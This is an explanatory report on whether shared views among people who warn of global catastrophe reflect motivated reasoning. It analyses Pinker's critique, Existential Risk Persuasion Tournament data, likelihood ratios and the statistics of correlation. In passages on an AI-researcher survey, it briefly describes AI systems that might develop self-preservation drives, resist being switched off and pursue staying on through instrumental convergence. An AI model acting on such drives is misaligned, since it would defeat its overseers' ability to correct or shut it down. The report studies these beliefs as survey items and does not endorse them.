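# How to judge whether shared views among people who warn of catastrophe show motivated reasoning

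## What the charge of motivated reasoning says and what would support it

Catastrophic-risk advocates are people who publicly argue that one or more global catastrophes are likely enough to deserve much more attention than they get. Many warn of several. Someone who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often also worries about engineered viruses and nuclear war, and shares other views with the people who worry about those. This is an example of clustering, which means that a person's view on one question predicts that person's views on others better than chance would. Critics see it as a sign of motivated reasoning, which roughly means that the advocates believe what they want to believe. Defenders attribute it to shared values, shared premises or the same evidence.

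The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), in which 169 experts and experienced forecasters estimated several global risks, provides some of the data needed to measure how strongly the views cluster. But we could conclude little from strong clustering without knowing what it is evidence for.

### How several dangers became one subject

For much of the twentieth century, largely separate groups worried about different dangers. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because the consequences of their work alarmed them, and the magazine introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947. Environmental writers of the same period warned about soil erosion, pollution and population growth. Isaac Asimov wrote a book on the whole range of possible catastrophes in 1979, but a unified field of study emerged only in the early 2000s, according to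 *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024).

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as a danger that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently reduce its potential. He listed hostile nanotechnology, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered viruses, natural disease, asteroids, runaway global warming, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody switches off. He left out supervolcanoes and air pollution, which he thought too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster, and moderate global warming, which he thought humanity could endure. In his view, ordinary habits would cope badly with all the listed risks, because nobody learns by trial and error from an event that leaves no survivors, and because protection is a public good that benefits every country and all later generations,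 whoever pays for it.

The astronomer Martin Rees covered much of this for general readers in *Our Final Century* (2003), as did the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). Institutes followed, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Rees helped to found. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes the statement as setting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

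People who warn of catastrophe come from several schools of thought. Beard and Torres distinguish an early wave of transhumanists, who hoped to remake human life through technology, from a wave of longtermists, who aim to create as much value as possible over the long future. The longtermists have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. A later wave came from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Individual scholars have moved among all these groups, often without feeling that they had changed their minds.

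### The charge and the replies

The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, makes the charge plainly in *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* (2026), which lists people and bodies that warn of both climate change and AI. Bill McKibben wrote *The End of Nature*, an early book on climate change, in 1989, and signed the CAIS statement in 2023. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned of ecological collapse and now warns of AI. In January the *Bulletin* set its clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, citing AI along with nuclear war and climate change. The writer concludes that the threats are interchangeable and that "the remedy is always centralized control over society".

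*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in the magazine Palladium, is more careful. It covers nuclear war, resource depletion, overpopulation, global warming and AI, notes that civilisation has survived, and suggests that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate apart from the trend.

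The best-known critic is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people who fear extinction from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of effective altruism and of the rationality community, a loose movement of people who try to reason better. He meant the habit of starting from a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. He returned to the subject in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), addressed to a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a debate, and at greater length that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). According to a Chinese news summary of the open letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he takes the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI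 agents seriously, and admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

Defenders have mostly replied by arguing about the risk itself. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers Pinker's arguments about intelligence one at a time, largely by pointing to what successive AI models could do. He also calls Pinker's public writing on the topic dishonourable. *AI #189*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, describes the broader campaign against AI safety groups as ad hominem. A 2018 blog post, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, argues that many mistaken predictions in the past cannot justify dismissing all such worries.

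All of this may be right and still not explain why the views cluster. The Dossier's own evidence contains a better reply to that part of the charge. McKibben said he signed because the world had failed to heed early warnings about climate change, so it seemed smart to think AI through. Anyone who believes that societies tend to ignore early warnings has grounds for more worry about both problems.

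### What motivated reasoning is

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard psychological account. It defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task", and it separates the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. Only the wish for a particular conclusion matters to the charge against people who warn of catastrophe, so this report defines motivated reasoning more narrowly, as reasoning in which wanting a conclusion, and not only the evidence, shapes which arguments a person seeks and accepts.

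Kunda's account is roughly that a person who wants to believe something searches memory for facts and rules that would support it, and may combine them into new beliefs that support it further. The person then accepts the conclusion if the resulting case looks as if it would persuade a dispassionate observer. For example, a student who hopes to do well remembers past successes more readily than failures and feels that the record clearly supports this hope, without noticing that a different hope would have brought up different memories. But a person who finds no respectable justification does not accept the desired conclusion, and people often do accept conclusions they dislike.

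Sincerity doesn't rebut a charge of motivated reasoning, and neither does a well-built argument, since the wish to reach a conclusion takes effect through arguments. Showing that an author has thought about bias doesn't settle much either. In 2002, Bostrom suggested that films and novels make dramatic disasters feel more realistic than dull ones, and that correcting for this might raise the probability of existential risks as a group. A critic will notice that the correction favoured his own view, but it may also be a good correction, and a reader can't tell from the text whether it was motivated.

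The definition requires the critic to name something the advocates want. The Dossier names state control of the economy. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* names self-regard. It says the industry's leaders have cultivated a myth of their own genius, now seem to believe it, and imply that AI is dangerous because people so brilliant are making it. That motive could explain why people who build AI fear it, but it gives them no reason to fear pandemics or asteroids, so it predicts rather little clustering. Pinker named no motive in his 2023 complaint about a shared habit of stacking weak assumptions. Such a habit would be a serious fault and would produce clustering, but it is a fault of method, and a person could have it while dreading every conclusion it led to.

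In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could also be explained by people's prior beliefs, which made the flattering conclusions they reached seem plausible. Kunda calls this the most damaging criticism the motivational view had faced. It applies equally to claims of motivated reasoning among advocates who share prior beliefs about technology and governments.

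### Other ways to arrive at the same views

Selection means that the members of a group resemble each other because of who joined. An institute for the study of existential risk will attract people who already think such risks are worth studying. Beard and Torres say that early exposure to science fiction strongly influenced many scholars in the field, which would make them alike before they met. If selection alone explains their shared views, members held those views before they joined.

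People's views can also change after they join a group, through conformity. In *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*, Joshi describes two tendencies: to believe what one's community believes, and to believe what its high-status members believe. He argues that saying one thing while thinking another is tiring and risky, so social rewards end up changing what people believe as well as what they say. Conformity is a kind of motivated reasoning when people adopt a view because they want to belong. But deference can also be sensible. Joshi cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who holds that other people's belief in something is usually evidence for it. A newcomer who defers to colleagues for that reason need not want any particular answer.

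Temperament is easy to confuse with motive. An anxious person may give high estimates for every danger without wishing for any of them, and a cheerful person may give low ones. Pinker's 2018 chapter frames its discussion as a division between pessimists and optimists. Torres, quoted in the forum post *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, calls this division a straw man. That may be fair as a criticism of how the chapter describes the arguments, but temperament could still affect the estimates. Bostrom found the research on biases in risk estimation ambiguous, and cautioned that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would not easily apply to existential ones.

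Finally, people may agree because they have looked at the same evidence, or because they share a premise that affects their estimates of several risks. Bostrom, for example, argues that attack may be easier than defence in nanotechnology, and that in biotechnology nobody can guarantee defence will keep pace. He also expects an arms race in nanotechnology to resemble the nuclear one, which happened even though people predicted it. A reader's estimates of several risks will rise or fall together depending on whether they accept these points. Shared values can also lead people to the same priorities. Bostrom thought the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the total probability were about 1%, because so much is at stake. Two people who share that view can agree that all these risks are neglected while disagreeing about how likely any of them is.

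Critics therefore do better to look at unrelated questions (philosophers call them orthogonal), where an answer to one gives no reason to favour any answer to the other. Joshi's examples come from American politics, where a person's positions on abortion and the minimum wage predict their positions on guns and immigration with reasonable accuracy. Philosophers dispute what such clusters prove. Questions about nuclear war and AI are less separate, since beliefs about arms races bear on both.

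### How much clustering can show

A useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under a rival. Suppose the probability of clustering is 0.9 under bias and 0.6 under sound reasoning from shared premises. These figures are invented, but they are fair to the critic. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

To see what a ratio of 1.5 does, take an observer who starts with a 30% suspicion that a group is biased, and imagine 100 such groups. Of the 30 biased ones, 27 show clustering. Of the 70 sound ones, 42 do. The observer who finds clustering is therefore looking at one of 69 groups, 27 of them biased, and 27 / 69 is about 39%. The same sum in odds form is

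posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (0.3 / 0.7) × 1.5 ≈ 0.64,

which again comes to about 39%. The suspicion has grown by nine percentage points, and "biased" is still the less likely answer. An observation with probability 0.9 under bias and 0.1 under sound reasoning would have a ratio of 9, and would take the same observer from 30% to about 79%.

Hand-picked examples add little evidence of motivated reasoning. A writer who looks for people who warn of both climate change and AI will find some whether or not the wider group is biased, so each example has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Treating McKibben, Harari and the *Bulletin* as three separate observations, each with a ratio of 1.5, would wrongly raise the probability of motivated reasoning from 30% to about 59%.

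The ratio also depends on which rival explanation is being compared with motivated reasoning. Suppose a group's estimates moved together even on questions that no common premise connects. That would be surprising if shared premises explained the group's agreement, so it would be strong evidence for motivated reasoning over shared premises. But it would be almost no evidence for motivated reasoning over temperament, which could easily produce the same pattern. Better evidence would distinguish motivated reasoning from all the alternatives. For example, people might demand more of a reassuring study than of an alarming one of equal quality, or their views on unrelated questions might shift toward those of a group's leaders after they joined. Experiments on motivated reasoning test directly for the first of these, uneven standards of evidence.

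### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Showing that an advocate's fear of pandemics is motivated would not make pandemics any less dangerous. Inferring that a belief is false from how a person came to hold it is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Joshi illustrates why with a person who might defer to an oracle out of blatant favouritism. If the oracle happens to be reliable, the resulting beliefs will be mostly true. The case is worse if the person chose her from several supposed oracles for the architecture of her temple, because any truth in the beliefs is then luck, but they could still be true.

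If the charge is true, the believer's testimony deserves less weight. Joshi imagines drawing ten marbles from the top of an urn and getting eight blue and two red, which suggests that most of the marbles are blue. Then one learns that the red marbles contain iron filings and that somebody shook the urn beforehand, so the red ones will have sunk. This should make one less confident that most of the marbles are blue, and perhaps lead one to suspend judgement, but it would be odd to conclude that most are red.

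Likelihood ratios give the same result. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is serious, and an expert would warn of it with probability 0.9 if it were serious and 0.3 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a warning raises the listener's estimate to 25%. If the listener then learns that the expert wants to warn and would have done so with probability 0.9 in either case, the ratio drops to 1 and the estimate returns to 10%. It does not fall below 10%, because a warning that was equally likely in either case is not evidence of safety.

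Doubts about a speaker's motives weaken an argument less when listeners can check it for themselves. Bostrom reports that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and an astronomer can test that figure without knowing anything about Bostrom's hopes. The urn problem remains, because a motivated advocate may still leave out studies that point the other way. Bostrom also writes that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he calls this his subjective opinion and says that he lacks the space to elaborate. Doubts about his judgement matter a good deal here because the reader has little else to go on. Pinker mocks numbers of this sort as "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

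The discount applies equally to people who offer reassurance. Joshi observes that hardly anyone suffers personally for being wrong about climate change. That is true whether they play the danger down or play it up. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the psychologist Dan Kahan notes that expert scientists sometimes engage in motivated reasoning too. He adds that people may detect it only in those who disagree with them, which would itself be motivated reasoning.

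## Measuring whether the views cluster

Critics and defenders both tend to assume that the views cluster, but they don't always mean the same thing. The charge of motivated reasoning is mostly that estimates for different risks, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, go together. Much of the evidence people cite shows instead that a person's opinions about a single risk fit together, or that risk estimates go with values or policies. For example, someone who expects AI systems to resist being switched off also wants researchers to worry about catastrophe, and people who think AI is dangerous want companies to build it slowly. Opinions about one risk can fit together without extending to others, since a specialist in nuclear weapons could have closely connected opinions about nuclear war and no particular view about pandemics.

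Clustering is also different from agreement. If every member of an institute puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from pandemics at 5%, the members agree completely. But within the institute, nobody's answer about AI helps predict their answer about pandemics, because the answers don't vary. The clustering appears only when someone compares the members with people outside.

### Estimates for different risks

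The XPT is useful here because every participant had to estimate the main risks, whatever their speciality. The organisers recruited 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general, and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They finished in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so their views on AI may have changed a good deal since.

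*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Karger described four stages. Participants first gave estimates in private. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what the other teams had said. Participants wrote explanations throughout, and the organisers paid prizes for the ones that teammates found most useful.

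A catastrophe, for the purposes of the tournament, meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The extinction questions asked how likely it was that a given danger would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 or 2100. These were the median answers for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
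| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |

The experts' figures for AI and nuclear war come from different people, the specialists in each subject, so the table can't show whether the same individuals worried about both. That would require comparing each person's answers across risks.

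The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that estimates were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This is the clearest available evidence that estimates for different risks cluster. But the announcement gives no correlation coefficients, so "highly" is rather vague. A coefficient of 0.3 would mean that people's AI estimates accounted for about 9% of the variation in their nuclear estimates (the square of 0.3), and a coefficient of 0.8 would mean 64%. The announcement also doesn't report whether the pattern held among experts and superforecasters separately.

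Another of the institute's findings supports the same conclusion. The organisers asked participants to predict each other's answers, and those who predicted most accurately gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

The clustering was weaker on shorter-run questions, where the organisers found little difference between the typical forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and those of the third least worried. Surprisingly, someone's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was a better guide to their view of nuclear war than to their view of AI in the next few years. Karger suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect regulators to respond, and neither belief is specifically about AI.

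Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, which left the experts' estimate about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views. Since views changed so little, discussion during the tournament probably didn't cause most of the clustering. One could check this by calculating the correlations from the private answers alone.

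### The spread behind the medians

The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the tournament's public data, 88 superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

The 15 experts on existential risk in general agreed much more closely about 2100. They had almost no outliers, although their answers still differed by a factor of ten or even a hundred. But they split widely on extinction from AI by 2030. Critics might attribute the agreement about 2100 to groupthink and defenders might attribute it to expertise, but either explanation would lead us to expect some agreement about 2030 too.

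However, it may not show much disagreement about the world. Someone who says 1 in 10,000 and someone who says 1 in a billion may both mean "almost certainly not", and few people have practice telling such numbers apart. The organisers also gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. That could have pulled the long-run answers closer together even if the participants didn't reason alike.

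Other subjects besides AI have this problem too. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's answers into annual risks and compares the 95th percentile with the 5th, leaving out the zeros, most of which came from superforecasters. Across four categories of extinction risk, the 95th percentile was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th.

With answers this spread out, the strength of a correlation depends heavily on how one calculates it. Take four invented forecasters:

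| Forecaster | Extinction from AI | Extinction from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 0.01% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| D | 0.01% | 1% |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns is 0.99, which looks like near-perfect clustering, but almost all of it is due to A. Among the other three, the more someone worries about AI, the less they worry about nuclear war. The correlation falls to 0.32 if we take logarithms first, so that each tenfold difference counts equally, and to 0.2 if we use only the order of the answers. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst who takes logarithms has to drop answers of zero or replace them with an arbitrary tiny number. Anyone who claims that estimates are "highly correlated" should therefore give the method as well as the coefficient.

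### Opinions about a single risk

Surveys that ask only about AI can show a different kind of clustering. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with research or professional experience of machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The statements included "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

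Field found two clusters of belief. People who thought they could always switch AI off also tended to think that future systems would be tools without goals of their own, and that others overstated the risks. He calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, tended to believe that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

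Field drew a network in which a line connects two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He chose the statements with the strongest correlations for the network, and he didn't use a clustering method to sort the respondents into camps. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer then accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. It is probably not due to chance, because with 111 respondents, a correlation that large between two unrelated questions would turn up less than once in a hundred tries. But a network of fairly weak links is compatible with many respondents holding a mixture of both views.

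Some of the correlation also comes from combining different kinds of respondent. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. On the statement that risks are overstated they averaged 1.57, and the remaining respondents averaged about 3.29. On the statement about turning AI off, the averages were 1.29 and about 2.91. Even if the two opinions had nothing to do with each other among safety researchers, and nothing to do with each other among everyone else, putting everyone in one sample would produce a correlation. Its size is the share of safety researchers, times the share of everyone else, times the two gaps between the averages, divided by the two standard deviations:

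0.093 × 0.907 × 1.72 × 1.62 / (1.19 × 1.32) ≈ 0.15.

That is more than half of the 0.25 needed for a line in the network, and it comes from roughly ten people. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, so they may resemble each other more than safety researchers in general do.

Field acknowledges other limits. About 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey. He also chose the nine statements from objections that came up often in earlier interviews with AI researchers. These statements were already parts of one familiar argument, so one would expect answers to them to correlate.

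Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (the correlation was −0.23). But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave respondents one of four short passages to read, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that left out extinction. Opinions hardly moved, and he found no significant difference between the passages. A short passage can't teach much about the subject, but the result gives his explanation little support.

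This evidence shows that opinions about AI partly cluster, so an advocate who believes that AI will resist control, that nobody will be able to turn it off and that researchers should be concerned should be counted as holding something closer to one opinion than to three. The evidence doesn't show whether people who worry about AI also worry about pandemics.

### Risk estimates, values and policies

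Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The answers correlated strongly with opinions about risk. For example, those who said "never" averaged 1.8 on the statement that we can always turn AI off, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted it soon.

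This link between estimates and policies is hardly suspicious, because a person who believes that a machine might escape control has reason to want it built later or not at all. An unrelated question would be a better test. Field came close to asking one by asking respondents whether they agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about. About 57% agreed, and respondents' answers correlated very little with their other beliefs.

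Field treats this as common ground and says that support was similar across professional groups. In his own data, however, safety researchers averaged 4.29 on this statement, while academics averaged 3.29 and people in industry 3.21. A one-point gap is large on a five-point scale, though with about ten safety researchers it could partly be luck. The question is worth putting to a larger sample, because a critic would expect community membership to affect the answers.

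The XPT included a better test of whether different estimates lead to different priorities. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, and how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share each time, except that in the closing survey superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI for the $50 billion.

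So two groups whose typical estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight had much the same priorities for additional money. They may have thought that AI received too little funding for its size or, like Bostrom, that even a small chance of extinction was worth a lot of effort. Either way, a critic can't infer someone's estimate of the risk from the causes they support.

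### What surveys of the public leave out

Polls of the general public often cover several risks at once, but they usually report only how many people worry about each one. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that nuclear war would cause the end of the human race, and 44% thought the same of AI. These figures are consistent with almost any amount of clustering. If everyone who feared AI also feared nuclear war, 44% of respondents would fear both. If the two groups overlapped as little as possible, only 14% would. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 31% would (0.70 × 0.44). Measuring the clustering requires knowing how many people gave both answers.

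Another survey format, which lets people choose only one danger, can't show whether their fears cluster. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked members of the public to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. The answers show which danger people put first, but someone who fears every danger on the list could give the same answer as someone who fears only nuclear war.

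Polls that ask for probabilities avoid this, but their results can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The XPT's organisers surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These were between the experts' and the superforecasters' answers, or close to them. The organisers then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked them to answer again in terms of odds. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000, though the respondents had presumably learned nothing new about AI, viruses or bombs.

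The examples gave respondents something to compare extinction with, but they may also have pulled the answers down, just as the percentage scale had held them up. The lower numbers are therefore not necessarily the accurate ones. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the organisers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, so they may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

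A change of wording that lowered everybody's estimates equally would not change the correlation between them. But differences in how people express small probabilities can create a correlation. Suppose Anna and Ben both consider AI and nuclear war extremely unlikely to end humanity. Anna writes 1% for anything extremely unlikely, and Ben writes 0.001%. Anna will appear a thousand times as worried as Ben about both risks. Karger's example of such a habit was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked for her probability that AI would cause extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%.

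It is possible to calculate how much correlation such habits could produce. Suppose that the logarithm of each estimate is the sum of what the person believes about that risk and a personal habit that affects all of that person's answers equally. Suppose also that beliefs about the two risks are unrelated to each other and to the habit, and that they vary equally. Then

correlation = variance of habits / (variance of habits + variance of beliefs).

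If habits vary as much as beliefs do, the correlation is 0.5, even though people's beliefs about AI are unrelated to their beliefs about nuclear war. If habits vary only a third as much as beliefs, the correlation is still 0.25, the same size as the weakest links in Field's network.

It is unclear how much this affects the XPT's own participants, because by the time of the 2024 interview the organisers had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time, so they should be less easily swayed, and many of the experts had thought about these risks before. In the tournament, the two groups' medians for asteroids and other natural causes were almost identical, which counts against the simplest version of the worry, that experts gave higher numbers than superforecasters for anything frightening. Karger took this as a sign that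 experts weren't uniformly more alarmed.

That is weak evidence, though, because anyone can look up how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so people's habits with numbers would have little effect on their answers. A better check would be to ask each participant a few questions about rare events whose frequencies the organisers know but participants can't easily look up, such as deaths from some unusual accident. If the people who overestimated those also gave the highest figures for AI and pandemics, part of the clustering would come from how they use numbers.

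### What recruitment does to a correlation

How people come to be in a survey can create clustering in their views, hide it or even reverse it. Imagine a town of 100 people, where half worry about AI and half about pandemics. Those who worry about AI are no more or less likely than the others to worry about pandemics, so 25 people worry about both, 25 only about AI, 25 only about pandemics and 25 about neither. Now suppose that everyone with at least one of these concerns, and nobody else, joins a society for preventing catastrophe.

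The society has 75 members, and 50 of them worry about AI. That is two thirds, compared with half of the town. The same is true of pandemics. Nobody in the town has changed their mind about anything, but a visitor who noticed that members worry more about both dangers than the town as a whole might suspect that they had talked each other into it.

Inside the society the two concerns now work against each other. Of the 50 members who worry about AI, only half also worry about pandemics. But all 25 members who don't worry about AI worry about pandemics, because otherwise they wouldn't be members. One third of the members hold both concerns, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The correlation is

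(1/3 − 4/9) / (2/3 × 1/3) = −0.5.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and it can make the same people seem to support opposite conclusions. A critic who compares the society with the town finds that members worry more about both dangers, while a defender who surveys only the members finds that those who worry about one danger are less likely to worry about the other. Neither result is evidence about motivated reasoning, and a survey of all 100 townspeople would show the true correlation, which is zero.

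Other ways of recruiting raise the correlation. Suppose a researcher surveys equal numbers of people from an anxious group, where 90% hold each of two concerns, and a relaxed group, where 10% do. Within each group, the two concerns are independent. In the combined sample, 41% of people hold both concerns (the average of 81% and 1%), compared with the 25% expected under independence. Combining the groups is enough to produce a correlation of 0.64, because most people who hold either concern come from the anxious group.

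The mix of participants in the XPT probably affected the measured correlation in both directions. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they didn't believe the risks were serious. If many people like them stayed away, the tournament lost participants who would have given low estimates for every risk, which would have lowered the correlation. Experts who specialise in whatever worries them most would also lower it. But the tournament combined superforecasters with a generally more worried group of experts, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, and that would have raised it. Calculating the correlation separately for each group would remove the effect of combining them, but not the effect of who stayed away.

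## Estimating how much agreement shared premises would produce

Suppose a survey corrected for recruitment and for people's habits with numbers, and still found a correlation of 0.4 between estimates for AI and estimates for nuclear war. Whether that is suspicious depends on how strongly unbiased people's estimates would correlate. It is best to estimate this before seeing the result, because anyone who knows the result can think of enough links between the two dangers to explain it.

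### Links between the dangers

Some dangers have common causes, and great-power war is the usual example. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Ord imagined pressing a button that ruled out such wars for a century. He guessed that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) lists other common factors, including regulation that changes more slowly than technology, and dangerous technology in the hands of a few people. Ord argues that if a technology becomes so cheap that a hundred times as many people can misuse it, the small number of past attacks is not very reassuring.

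One danger can also raise the risk of another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI-enabled cyberattacks making war more likely. The link between AI and engineered pathogens is better quantified. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

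An expert who expects those capabilities should therefore worry more about both epidemics and AI. But the two worries are less closely linked if people are unsure whether the capabilities will arrive. If the annual risk of an epidemic is 1.5% with the capabilities and 0.3% without them, someone who is 90% sure they will arrive should put the risk at 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 0.3% = 1.38%, and someone who is 10% sure should put it at 0.42%. That is about a threefold difference. It would be fivefold if one person were certain the capabilities would arrive and the other were certain they would not.

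Forecasters later responded to trial evidence about this link. In 2025, an organisation called Active Site tested whether access to LLMs improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. Still, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the other steps. A model that helps in the laboratory may not help anyone start an epidemic, and most epidemics would not end civilisation.

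Estimates for different dangers can also move together even if none of the dangers affects another. On his website, Ord distinguishes two reasons for lower estimates of climate risk. People reduced emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which made the world safer. Researchers also found evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which means the world had been safer all along. Learning that societies are resilient would also mean the world had been safer all along, but it would lower estimates for many dangers at once.

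In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, said that his view of the world would lead him to expect many more disasters that kill millions than actually happen. Perhaps societies are better at preventing disasters than he thought, in which case he should worry less about pandemics, war and AI. Ord thought humanity's survival so far might be a sign of resilience, or might only mean that asteroids rarely hit the Earth. Two forecasters who interpret that history differently could disagree about nearly every risk.

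A high estimate for one catastrophe should also lower a person's estimates for later ones, because humanity may not survive to face them. Suppose a pandemic would have a 10% chance of ending humanity between 2050 and 2100 if anyone were still alive in 2050. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of killing everyone before then should put the pandemic risk at 5%, while someone who gives AI 1% should put it at 9.9%. The effect hardly matters for people with low estimates, but it is a useful check on very high ones. Because humanity can die out only once, nobody can coherently give 60% to extinction from AI and 60% to extinction from a pandemic.

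### How much correlation a premise produces

In a hypothetical large group of forecasters, half believe that states will fail to cooperate. Those who reject this premise typically put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and of nuclear war at 0.01%. The premise raises both estimates tenfold, so those who hold it typically say 1% and 0.1%.

Individual forecasters also differ from these typical answers, and their reasons for differing on one risk are unrelated to their reasons on the other. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 on a log10 scale, so about two thirds of forecasters give answers within a factor of five of what is typical for people who share their view of the premise.

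The premise adds 1 to the scores of half the forecasters and nothing to the rest, which gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25. The remaining differences have a variance of 0.7² = 0.49. Since the estimates have only the premise in common,

correlation = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.49) ≈ 0.34.

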